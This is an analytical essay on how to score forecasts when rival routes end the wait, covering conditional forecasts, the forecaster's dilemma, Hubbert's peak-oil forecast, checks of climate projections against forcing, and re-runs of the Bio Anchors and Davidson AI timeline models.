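A's score of 0.105 is good, but it was easy to get. A sceptic who believed that A's method would level off and never reach the threshold would have given "not yet" 100 percent and scored 0. An observer who thought A and the sceptic equally likely to be right should now be 47 percent confident in A's model, down from 50. The rival's win neither confirms nor refutes the model, and A cannot cite the score as a success.

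Even this weak evidence depends on an assumption that often fails. An evaluator who treats the rival's win as censoring, and uses the result to judge how A's method would have done alone, assumes that the rival's arrival was unrelated to the method's progress. But funding can link the two. For example, A's method might be on track to reach the threshold in 2027 on 50 of 100 benchmarks, but be stalled on the other 50 and need until 2030. Laboratories can see this early in 2026, so they pay for a rival wherever the method is stalled, and the rival wins that year.

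The evaluator sees 50 benchmarks on which the method arrived in 2027 and 50 on which it had not arrived when the wait ended in 2026. A forecaster who said that the method always arrives in 2027 gets a perfect average score of 0. A forecaster who gave the true probabilities, 50 percent to 2027 and 50 percent to 2030, gets 0.35. The false forecast scores better because rivals ended the wait on exactly those benchmarks where the method would have arrived in 2030.

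Guan's score ranks forecasts correctly in the same example. A forecaster who gave 50 percent to a rival winning in 2026 and 50 percent to A's method in 2027 gets a penalty of 0.69 on every benchmark, and no other forecast, if repeated for all 100, gets a lower average. The forecaster who ignored rivals gets an infinite penalty.

He still had the cause-specific hazard right, because A's method did reach the threshold in 2027 wherever nothing had reached it by the end of 2026. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) makes the same distinction in medicine. Researchers can estimate the hazard of death from heart disease by treating other deaths as censoring, but that estimate does not describe a world in which people die only of heart disease.

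Laboratories can also cut spending on A's method because the rival looks promising. If they halved it at the start of 2026, the method was almost certain to fall short that year, and the "not yet" is even weaker evidence about a model that assumed full spending.

Collecting more results would not reveal the problem. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) supposes that each cause of death has a hidden date, when it would kill an animal if it were the only danger. He proves that any record of which cause came first, and when, is consistent with the hidden dates being independent and also with infinitely many ways they could be related. A good fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore not evidence that the dates are independent.

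Assuming independence can cause a large error. In one of Tsiatis's invented examples, 37 percent of animals would live to age 10 if only the first disease existed, but the usual calculation gives 14 percent, even with perfect data. The dates when each AI method would reach the threshold on its own are probably related too. Cheaper chips speed up many routes at once, while a fixed research budget means that more money for one route leaves less for the others. We can't tell from a list of winners and dates which effect is stronger.

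### Conditions named in advance

A could have avoided the dispute by publishing a *conditional forecast*, which applies only if a condition named in advance is met. For example, she could have written, "If my method is the first to reach the threshold, it will do so on these dates." If a rival wins, the forecast is void and the evaluator leaves it out of the average. (She must not enter it as a zero, because zero is a perfect log score.)

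Such a forecast has a proper score. Let $C$ be the condition, $Q$ what the forecaster believes, and $Q_C$ her beliefs about the date if the condition holds. If she publishes $P$, she expects a penalty of

$$Q(C) \times S(P, Q_C).$$

Her forecast of the date does not change $Q(C)$, her probability that the condition will hold, so she gets her best expected score by making the other factor as small as possible. Under a proper rule, that factor is smallest at $P = Q_C$. But the score does not depend on whether she was right about the condition. Two forecasters who publish the same conditional dates get the same score, even if one thought a rival was almost certain to win and the other thought that was almost impossible.

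"The date, given that my method comes first" differs from "the date of my method" because a slow method gives a rival more time to overtake it. The cases in which the method comes first are therefore disproportionately those in which it was fast. If A's dates for her method are right and the rival is independent of it, the table gives the correct conditional forecast, which places her last 10 percent in 2030.

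| Year | Date of A's method | Given that it comes first, rival at 15% a year | Given that it comes first, rival at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| 2027 | 20% | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| 2028 | 40% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| 2029 | 20% | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 7.1% | 1.9% |

A weak rival makes little difference, but with a strong one A should triple her probability for 2026, even though her opinion of the method has not changed. If she published the dates in the first column under the condition "my method comes first", she would average 1.62 against the strong rival, compared with a best possible average of 1.35.

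She could choose a different condition, such as "if no other method reaches the threshold by the end of 2029". If the methods are independent, the correct forecast under this condition is the date her method reaches the threshold. But B would expect the forecast to be void 48 percent of the time, including when her method got there first in 2026 and a rival followed in 2028. If cheap chips help both methods, the condition also changes what she should forecast, because three more years without a rival would suggest that chips had stayed expensive.

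A condition on spending, such as "if laboratories spend at least this much on my method every year until 2029", is closer to what A's model describes. But it would be met mostly when the method was doing well, since laboratories tend to stop funding methods that stall. Outsiders also have to be able to check any condition. A condition like "if there are no major breakthroughs" lets A decide afterwards whether her forecast counted.

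*Forecaster's Dilemma* describes two weighted versions of the log score, and an evaluator can use the second to score the condition as well. The conditional likelihood score rescales the part of a forecast that lies in a chosen region so that it adds up to 1, and scores it only if the outcome lands there, much as a void condition does. The censored likelihood score applies the ordinary log score if the outcome lands inside the region, and otherwise scores the probability that the forecaster gave to landing outside. Suppose the region is everything except a rival win by the end of 2029. B gave such a win 26.6 percent, so if the rival wins, his penalty is 1.32, while A's is again infinite. A forecaster who publishes conditional dates should therefore publish her probability for the condition beside them.

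### Excuses made after the outcome

Forecaster A attached no condition to her published forecast. In 2027 she can say that she was right except for the surprise, as experts often do after a miss. If the evaluator accepts this defence, he drops the forecasts that failed because of a rival route and scores the rest.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch and colleagues) explains why he should refuse. The title refers to a forecaster whom people judge only after something extreme has happened. Such a forecaster does best by predicting disaster every time. The paper's best-known example is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and the scientists were not finally acquitted until 2015.

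Lerch and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and three forecasts. The "perfect" forecast uses all available information. The "unconditional" forecast uses only the overall spread of outcomes. The "extremist" forecast is the perfect forecast shifted far too high.

| Average score (lower is better) | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all outcomes | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
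| Log score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| CRPS, highest 5 percent only | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Log score, highest 5 percent only | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecast ranks last by a wide margin when scored on all the outcomes, but first when scored on only the highest 5 percent. This reversal disappears when the outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecast is then also close to the extreme values. Dates for AI milestones are much less predictable than that.

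The general result covers any scheme that gives some outcomes more weight than others. Multiply a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$. If the forecaster believes the density $g$, her best report is no longer $g$ but

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

An evaluator who scores only disasters gives ordinary outcomes zero weight, so forecasters get the best score by exaggerating the probability of disaster. Excusing surprises gives those outcomes zero weight, and forecasters then score best by leaving them out of the forecast.

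Suppose B's probabilities are exactly right and the evaluator scores both forecasters' dates at the end of 2029.

| Average log score for the date | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Rival wins excused | 1.48 | 1.51 |

The excuse puts A ahead, although B's forecast is correct and A's is not. The effect is stronger when the question asks which route arrives and when. B cannot beat A in any case that the evaluator still counts. If A's method wins in 2026, both forecasters score 2.30, where lower is better. If it wins in 2027, A scores 1.61 and B 1.77. In 2028 the scores are 0.92 and 1.24, in 2029 they are 1.61 and 2.10, and if nothing has arrived by then they are 2.30 and 2.95. The probability B gave to the rival can't improve his score, because the evaluator throws out every case in which it would have helped him. Once forecasters learn that surprises don't count, they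 will all do best to ignore rivals.

The formula for the best report is the one that makes a conditional forecast proper, so A might ask why leaving out rival routes is honest when she announces it and an excuse when she doesn't. When she announces it, her readers know that her dates apply only if no rival wins. An unqualified "2028" covers every route, so anyone who planned on it was let down when a rival won in 2026. Announcing the condition also prevents her from deciding afterwards whether a rival's win counts, such as by dismissing one in 2026 as a surprise but claiming one in 2028 as a success.

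An evaluator can still study a subset of forecasts if he selects them by their predictions rather than by the outcomes. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of supermarket items that sold nothing on a given day. Any error in the forecasts for those items must be on the high side, because a forecast of average sales is never below zero, so even perfect forecasts look biased. Tichy's remedy is to group the items by predicted sales and compare each group's average prediction with its average sales. For AI, the evaluator could collect every forecast that gave 90 percent or more to a single route and count how often that route arrived first. It would not be a fair test to start with the surprising outcomes and check who had predicted them.

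### When the mechanism matters more than the date

A's argument that some of her readers do not need the date is better than her argument from surprise. A laboratory deciding whether to put more money into her method wants to know what the money will buy, and a correct answer is still useful after another method reaches the threshold first. The laboratory cannot judge whether her answer is correct from the score for the date. This is a good reason to test her model separately, but not to change the score for the date.

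A's model can be tested separately from its predicted date because it also implies a score for her method each year at a given level of spending. Suppose that before the event she predicted a score of 70 for the end of 2026, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the sceptic, who expected the method to level off, predicted 62 with the same standard deviation. The method scores 70. An observer who began undecided between them should now be 88 percent confident in A's model, compared with 47 percent based on the date alone. If laboratories spent more or less than A assumed, the evaluator can first re-run the model with the actual spending, which is called an *input-corrected check*. The test still covers only the method's progress up to 70, not from 70 to 90.

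Using measured inputs in this way has some formal support. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer applies and such measurements allow the hidden dates to be recovered. Rodríguez describes a proposal by the economist James Heckman to use an input that affects only one event, and warns that researchers have to assume the input doesn't affect the others and cannot check this. Spending on A's method would be a poor choice of input, because funding her method may leave less money for the rival.

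The most direct test is to keep developing the method that lost the race. Allignol and colleagues note that critics of hidden dates have asked whether it makes sense to say that a patient could still die of something else after a fatal heart attack. Unlike that patient, a method that loses a race can continue to be developed. Rodríguez gives a similar case, in which researchers trace people who dropped out of a long-running survey to find out whether they have died. Once the researchers know both dates, they no longer have to guess how dropping out and dying are related. A laboratory that kept spending on A's method as she had assumed would find out whether it reached 90 in 2028. Few will want to pay for that once the rival is available, so the test on yearly scores is usually the best that an evaluator can get.

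He should run it on every forecaster's model, including those whose dates came true. If he checks the models only after a miss, he is again choosing cases by their outcome. He may clear A, whose method was on course when the rival overtook it, but he will miss any forecaster whose method had stalled and whose date came true only because a rival arrived on time.

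## Oil and climate projections checked against what happened

Unlike most AI forecasts, forecasts of oil output and global temperature are old enough to check both the date and the model behind it. M. King Hubbert's forecast of a peak in American oil output looked right for decades before it failed, and several climate projections missed the temperature largely because they assumed the wrong emissions. Defenders can argue in both cases that the model was sound, but the argument is much stronger for climate than for oil.

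### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, began with two facts about any fuel that exists in a fixed amount. Output starts at zero and must return to zero in the end, after one or more peaks. And if $P(t)$ is output in year $t$, the area under the curve is the total amount that people will ever produce:

$$Q_\infty = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,dt .$$

Anyone who knows the total can therefore rule out every curve that encloses a larger area.

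Hubbert put the total for American crude oil at 150 billion barrels. He took another geologist's figure of 110 billion for oil under land, raised it to 130 billion because producers had become better at extracting oil, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. He then drew the production curve by hand on a grid whose rectangles each represented 25 billion barrels. The area under it could cover six rectangles, and the country had already used up slightly more than two. Output was still rising, and old fields take a long time to run down, so he found it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that did not peak at about 1965.

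A rough calculation gives the same date. If output falls about as fast as it rose, it peaks when half the oil is gone, and half of 150 billion is 75 billion. American wells had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956. At about 2.5 billion a year, the remaining 22.5 billion would take nine years. Hubbert later replaced the hand-drawn curve with a formula, the logistic equation, which has this symmetry built in:

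$$P = rQ\left(1-\frac{Q}{Q_\infty}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the oil extracted so far and $r$ is the early growth rate. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* interprets $Q$ as a proxy for the size of the oil industry, which raises output, and the term in brackets as the share of oil still in the ground, which lowers output as it shrinks.

Hubbert also tested a total 50 billion barrels higher, an increase of eight times the oil in the giant East Texas field. This delayed his projected peak only to about 1970.

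### The record since 1956

American oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, according to Deming. Vaclav Smil's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020) puts this nearly 20 percent above Hubbert's forecast, which *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* gives as around 3 billion. Output fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock to release the oil inside, then raised it above the 1970 peak.

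| | Forecast with a total of 150 billion barrels | Forecast with a total of 200 billion barrels | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of peak | about 1965 | about 1970 | 1970, but output passed that peak in 2018 |
| Output in 2019 | under 0.35 billion barrels | under 0.75 billion barrels | 4.5 billion barrels |
| Total output | 150 billion barrels, ever | 200 billion barrels, ever | 239 billion barrels by 2021 |

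Admirers and critics of Hubbert's forecast disagree about which year he predicted. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, calls the curve that peaks in the early 1970s his famous prediction. Deming treats 1965 as the prediction and 1970 as an allowance for error. The 1956 paper supports Deming, because Hubbert introduced the larger total, which gives the later date, by supposing that his estimate was wrong. Even judged in 1971, his central date was about five years early. If the event is the highest output ever, which is the natural reading of his phrase "ultimate production peak", the two dates are now at least 54 and 49 years early.

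The peak in 1970 was also weak evidence that he had the right total. Adding a third to the total moved his predicted date by only five years, so a wide range of totals would have fitted a peak around that time.

His forecast for the world failed sooner. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a highest output of two and a half times the 1956 rate, which put the peak at about 2000. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* works out that highest output as 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world passed it in 1966 and produced 35.2 billion barrels in 2016. (These figures include liquids from natural gas, which Hubbert left out, but that cannot explain why output was nearly three times his maximum.)

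Using the actual rate of output makes Hubbert's forecast worse. If the total amount of oil is fixed, faster extraction uses it up sooner, so his model would then have put the peak well before 2000. But by 2011 the world had produced more than 1,250 billion barrels, and output was still rising.

### What his text excluded in advance

A defender of Hubbert can argue that he forecast the peak of conventional oil and was right. He says in the paper that his totals cover only oil that producers could extract with "present techniques", which recovered about a third of the oil underground. He lists oil shale separately, with about 1,000 billion barrels in the United States, and notes that other fossil fuels could supply liquid fuel when crude oil declined.

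Neither passage excludes the boom after 2008, which came mainly from oil that was already liquid but trapped in shale and other dense rock. This was crude oil, the quantity he was forecasting. The oil shale he listed, most of it in Colorado, is rock containing solid organic matter that has to be heated to make oil.

Hubbert also did not say that improved techniques would void his forecast. He thought they were unlikely to affect the date of the peak much if they came within 10 or 15 years, and would more probably slow the decline afterwards. He did not allow for techniques that would reverse the decline and set a new production record. Fracturing was therefore an unmodelled alternative that removed a limit he had predicted, and the miss counts against his headline forecast.

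Smil also objects to the shape of the curve. By 2000, American output was 2.3 times what Hubbert's symmetrical decline implied. Hubbert deserves credit for some of that gap because he had said that better recovery would slow the decline, but he didn't say by how much, so nobody can score that prediction. Alaskan oil, which raised output in the late 1970s, also accounts for some of the gap. Alaska was not yet a state when Hubbert made his forecast in 1956, and he gave no rule for whether to count its oil.

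The figure for 2000 still weakens the defence because it predates the fracturing boom. Most of the oil in it was conventional by any definition, and the curve was too low by more than half. Conventional wells kept producing after fracturing arrived, so an evaluator can still track their output. This is often impossible with an AI method once a rival has overtaken it, because the record of its progress is censored. A version of Hubbert's model limited to conventional oil correctly predicts the long decline but is badly wrong about its speed.

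Deming's more basic objection is that Hubbert had no reason to draw a single peak. Hubbert acknowledged in 1956 that output could pass through "one or several maxima", and gave Illinois as an example. Drillers there found their first fields from rocks visible at the surface, and output declined for some 25 years after those finds ran out. In 1937 they began exploring with seismographs, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert nonetheless modelled the national curve on Ohio's. Output in Ohio had declined steadily since the 1890s, but in 2019 it passed its 1890s peak.

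A known total limits how many more peaks there can be, so Deming goes too far in concluding that a single curve has little or no predictive value because another peak can always follow. Hubbert used a total this way for Illinois, where he expected a third cycle of discovery, about as large as all previous output, but thought a fourth unlikely. He mistakenly treated the total as almost fixed, when it depended on technique. He had reason to doubt his figure, since he had acknowledged a few years earlier that past estimates of oil reserves had usually been too low, often grossly so. He could have assigned some probability to a total above 200 billion barrels, but he drew no curve for one. In 1957, in an apparent rebuttal to the forecast, the oil economist Richard Gonzalez predicted that better techniques and new discoveries would prove estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels too low, and cited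 a government figure of 300 billion.

A good fit would not have proved his mechanism either. Deming cites Pennsylvania anthracite, whose output closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve although plenty of coal remains. Output fell because demand fell. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* fitted the logistic curve to world oil data up to 2016, and the match looked very good. But the fitted curve implied total production of about 1,920 billion barrels and a peak in 2001, while the oil already produced plus proved reserves came to more than 3,100 billion.

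How well Hubbert's American forecast scores depends on when it is evaluated, and the result of a famous bet about scarcity depended even more on its end date. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer, bet the economist Julian Simon that the combined price of five metals would rise by 1990 after inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich lost. But metal prices swing widely from decade to decade. They climbed steeply in the 2000s, so Ehrlich would have won the same bet if it had started in 2000. Neither result would be enough to settle whether population growth makes materials scarce.

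### Separating the physics from the emissions

A climate model calculates how much the planet warms in response to a change in *forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. The model does not calculate how much coal and oil people will burn, so a projection of future temperature can be wrong because the physics is wrong, the assumed emissions are wrong, or both.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tried to separate these errors. They collected 17 projections, 14 from eleven papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the first three reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared each projection with observations from its publication year to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of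 the main analysis because ten years of data were too few.

The first test compared each projection's rate of warming with the observed rate. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

Next they compared warming with forcing instead of with time, using a quantity called the implied transient climate response:

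$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

$\Delta T/\Delta F$ is the warming per unit of human-caused forcing, which they estimated by fitting a straight line to temperature against forcing. $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. The result is in degrees.

Suppose a model projects warming of 0.3 degrees a decade from an assumed rise in forcing of 0.6 watts per square metre a decade. Forcing actually rises by 0.4, and the planet warms by 0.2 degrees, so the projection is 50 percent too high. But the model's response is $3.7 \times 0.3/0.6$, or 1.85 degrees, and the observed response is $3.7 \times 0.2/0.4$, which is also 1.85 degrees. The error therefore came from the assumed emissions rather than the physics. An evaluator can test Forecaster A's model in the same way by dividing her method's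 gain by the money that laboratories spent on it.

With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections passed. The table shows some of the scores. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than predicting no change. Syukuro Manabe and J. Murray Mitchell published two of the earliest projections. The 1988 projections that James Hansen presented to the US Congress had three scenarios: high emissions (A), intermediate emissions (B, which he called perhaps the most plausible), and drastic emissions cuts (C).

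| Projection | Score for warming over time | Score for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54 percent, and its forcing rose 27 percent faster than the best estimate of what occurred. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21 percent too much per unit of forcing. The wrong emissions explain roughly half the error. Given the uncertainty in the observations, the remaining gap is small enough for the projection to pass.

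The correction did not improve the average score. Eight of the 17 scores rose, eight fell, and one stayed the same. Mitchell's projection is the clearest example of a score that fell. His projected temperatures were almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out: his model responded too strongly to forcing, and he assumed too little forcing. An evaluator who looked only at temperatures would have ranked his model near the top. Several other models of the 1970s had the same two faults. They ignored how the oceans delay warming, which made the response too strong, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide.

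A projection can pass because the observations are too uncertain to count against it, so the pass rate of 14 out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds. After the correction, Manabe's score fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and its uncertainty range widened from between 0.57 and 0.99 to between −0.11 and 0.94, yet he still passed. *Epstein Audit I* quotes Matthew Lilley, a lecturer at the Australian National University, who claims that the study's confidence intervals are wrongly calculated and far too wide, although he does not give the correct ones. He accepts that the models consistently did better than a prediction of no warming.

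### Where the correction breaks down

Dividing warming by forcing isolates the physics only if the two rise in proportion, which they roughly do when forcing grows slowly and steadily. But the oceans take decades to warm, so temperature lags behind a sudden change in forcing, which changes the ratio.

In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. The modelled planet keeps warming for a while as the oceans catch up, and the formula divides this warming by a very small rise in forcing. The implied response is therefore much too high, and the score drops from 0.66 to 0.28. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, acknowledged in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction "does not work well" for scenarios like C, in which forcing does not rise in a nearly straight line.

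The economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of the study, calculated responses of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 degrees for Scenarios A, B and C. The same model produced all three, so the differences can't come from its physics. Re-running Hansen's model with the forcing that occurred would be a better check, because it would reproduce the lag. Hausfather and colleagues worked from published formulas, tables and graphs, some nearly fifty years old, and used the division as a substitute for re-running the models.

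McKitrick's main objection is statistical. In his tests, shocks to forcing persisted, while temperature returned to a steady trend after a shock. Fitting a line between two such series can give a slope that looks precise but means little, so he compared their year-to-year changes instead. The later models still did not differ significantly from observations, but the ranges for the observed response were so wide that they included both zero and implausibly high values. He concluded that the records were too short to test the models.

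*Temperature Trends, Climate Attribution and the Nonstationarity Question* (McKitrick, Vogelsang and Christy, 2023) sets out a reply to this criticism from the statistical literature before examining it. If human activity is the main cause of warming, temperature must inherit the drift in forcing, so the two series are of the same kind. Year-to-year weather could easily hide that drift in a thirty-year record. McKitrick also admits that his alternative, using year-to-year changes, discards most of the information about slow effects, which are what the models predict. His criticism is a good reason to distrust narrow error ranges on the implied response, but it doesn't show that the models' physics was wrong.

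McKitrick also argues that the comparison of trends makes the models look more accurate than they were. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet early in the period, which made the later warming look steeper. When he removed the effects of volcanoes and of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, the observed trend from 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees a decade, compared with 0.28 for Scenario B. This adjustment is fair in principle, because an evaluator who excuses modellers for failing to predict emissions should also remove an eruption that happened to help them. But Hausfather and colleagues mention that Scenarios B and C also included volcanic events, and McKitrick removed the eruption only from the observations. He also didn't correct for Scenario B's excess forcing, so his result concerns its uncorrected temperature projection, which had already failed.

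### When correcting an input is fair

The input-corrected check works better for Hansen than for Hubbert, and the reasons apply to any forecast.

Hansen declared before the outcome that emissions were outside his model, and he published three emissions paths with the warming calculated for each. Hubbert's total of 150 billion barrels was the main content of his forecast, so replacing it with a larger number after 2018 is closer to writing a new forecast than to correcting an input. Spending counts as an external input to Forecaster A's projection because she stated that the projection assumed current spending.

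The input must also be measurable without using the outcome. Scientists estimate past climate forcing largely from the gases and particles in the air, although the effect of the particles remains uncertain. Nobody can measure the total amount of recoverable oil until production ends. Hubbert expected natural gas production to peak in about 1970, and his two methods of estimating the American total gave 540 and 860 trillion cubic feet. If an analyst infers the total from output and raises it whenever output rises, the model can never fail. Anyone who re-runs an AI timeline model can make the same mistake, for example by inferring the rate of algorithmic progress from the date the milestone was reached.

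The relation between the input and the outcome, and the conditions under which it holds, must also be fixed in advance. The climate study only partly meets this requirement. Each old model had a definite response to forcing, which nobody could alter afterwards, and the formula followed earlier research. But Hausfather and colleagues chose the comparison themselves, long after most of the outcomes were known. They kept Scenario C and counted it as a failure, though they could have dropped it on the ground that its forcing was too uneven for the method. Dropping it would have been reasonable only if they had announced that rule before calculating the scores, because a rule added later could have been used to excuse a failed projection.

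An evaluator has to correct the projections that passed as well as those that failed, and report any scores that get worse. Seven projections failed on temperature, and five of them passed after correction. If Hausfather and colleagues had corrected only the seven failures, they would have reported 15 passes instead of 14 and missed the cancelling errors in Mitchell's projection, which had one of the best temperature scores in the study.

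## Checks of models that forecast advanced AI

In 2025 John Crox re-ran a well-known model of AI timelines with updated inputs, which moved its forecast date from 2040 to about 2030. Hausfather and colleagues similarly corrected climate forecasts for emissions, but they could compare the results with warming that had already happened. Crox could check the model's inputs but not its date, because nobody has yet built an AI system that can do every kind of mental work.

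### From computing power to a date

The model goes back to Cotra's Biological Anchors report. According to Alexander's first review of the report, *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. She split the question into how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford that much.

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Nobody knew how much human-level AI would take, so Cotra used guesses based on biology. Most start from the computing power of the human brain and allow for how far ahead the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. An extreme guess counts the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted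 these guesses to get a probability distribution for the amount required.

Tom Davidson, who extended the model for Open Philanthropy in 2023, writes the amount a developer can afford as a product:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}.$$

"Software" is the quality of the training algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation, software has doubled. Suppose the largest training run used $E_0$ in 2020, effective compute grows by a factor $m$ each year, and human-level AI requires $R$. The date is then

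$$t = 2020 + \frac{\log (R/E_0)}{\log m}.$$

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, covering that distance takes 21.6 years, until about 2042. At a factor of 10.7 a year, it takes 11.7 years, until about 2032. Cotra's median was in the early 2050s, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly as it approached 1 percent of a large country's GDP.

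Davidson added a feedback effect, in which AI that can do only some mental tasks speeds up the research that improves chips and algorithms. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that a system able to do 20 percent of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value, needs one ten-thousandth of the effective compute needed to do all of them. He interpolates between those two points to estimate what share of the research is automated at each level of effective compute. As that share grows, software and hardware improve faster, so AI that can do every task arrives sooner. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

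The model still depends on $R$ even with the feedback. Davidson set his median requirement at $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he notes that the move from 20 to 100 percent would be much faster if the requirement were about $10^{31}$.

### The report card

Alexander draws on Crox's report card to explain why Cotra's date now looks late. Crox took his measurements from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI. But Alexander's figures do not match Crox's, and the difference changes the explanation.

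| Growth per year | Expected (Alexander) | Measured (Alexander) | Expected (Crox) | Measured (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.8x | 3.6x | 1.9x | 4x |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x | 1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 2.5x | 12x |

(The expected figures for computing power come from dividing expected effective compute by 1.3. Crox gives the measured growth as four to five times a year, and his total of 12 implies four.)

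Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide up the shortfall. On Alexander's figures, the share that algorithms explain is

$$\frac{\ln(3.0/1.3)}{\ln(10.7/3.6)} = 0.77 .$$

On Crox's figures, algorithms account for $\ln(3/1.3)/\ln(12/2.5)$, or 0.53, of the shortfall, and computing power accounts for nearly half. Alexander's account, in which Cotra and Davidson roughly foresaw the data centres and went badly wrong only on algorithms, depends on the higher share for algorithms. Alexander also uses 3.6 for both the expected growth in effective compute and the measured growth in computing power. That could be a coincidence, but neither his 3.6 nor his 10.7 appears in Crox's text. Crox's 2.5 is better documented, at least for Davidson, because Crox worked it out from the settings of Davidson's published model.

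Some of the error in computing power came from longer training runs, which Alexander says both models ignored. Developers can use more computation on a system by training it for longer on the same chips. Epoch estimates the trend in training time by fitting a line to its logarithm for 38 models released after 2020.

Cotra's spending forecast, by contrast, may have been too high. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, though she became less confident of this in 2022. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million. She still did much better than the forecasters in a 2022 tournament. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, already cost more than their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024. Putting the forecasters' figures for chips, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model moves its median from about 2050 to about 2090.

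According to both diagnoses, the estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of the oldest, AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards human-level AI would be slower, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no system can yet do, so she lengthened the halving time. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

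Her adjustment explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months means growth of 1.7 times a year, so using the study's figure unchanged would have closed about 30 percent of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. In the simple equation above, the date would have moved from 2042 to 2038. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

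### Does the corrected model give 2030?

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox's own results show that those numbers are not enough.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The figure of 2030 is Crox's average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035, most of which assume that growth will slow.

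Crox lowered the compute required for full automation from Davidson's $10^{36}$ FLOP to $2\times10^{32}$, a factor of 5,000. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and that the best of them had used about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP. He then extrapolated from that starting point using Davidson's model, which puts six orders of magnitude between 1 percent and 100 percent automation. His main evidence for the 2.5 percent was a set of research-engineering problems from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on which the leading systems scored about as well as human researchers given four hours. He calls this change the more debatable of the two, and acknowledges that a starting point of 0.25 or 15 percent would shift the result substantially.

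Only the new growth rates are an input-corrected check, and they give 2034. The lower requirement, like a larger total for Hubbert, re-estimates the forecast's central quantity. It may well be an improvement, but it was based on how capable AI had become.

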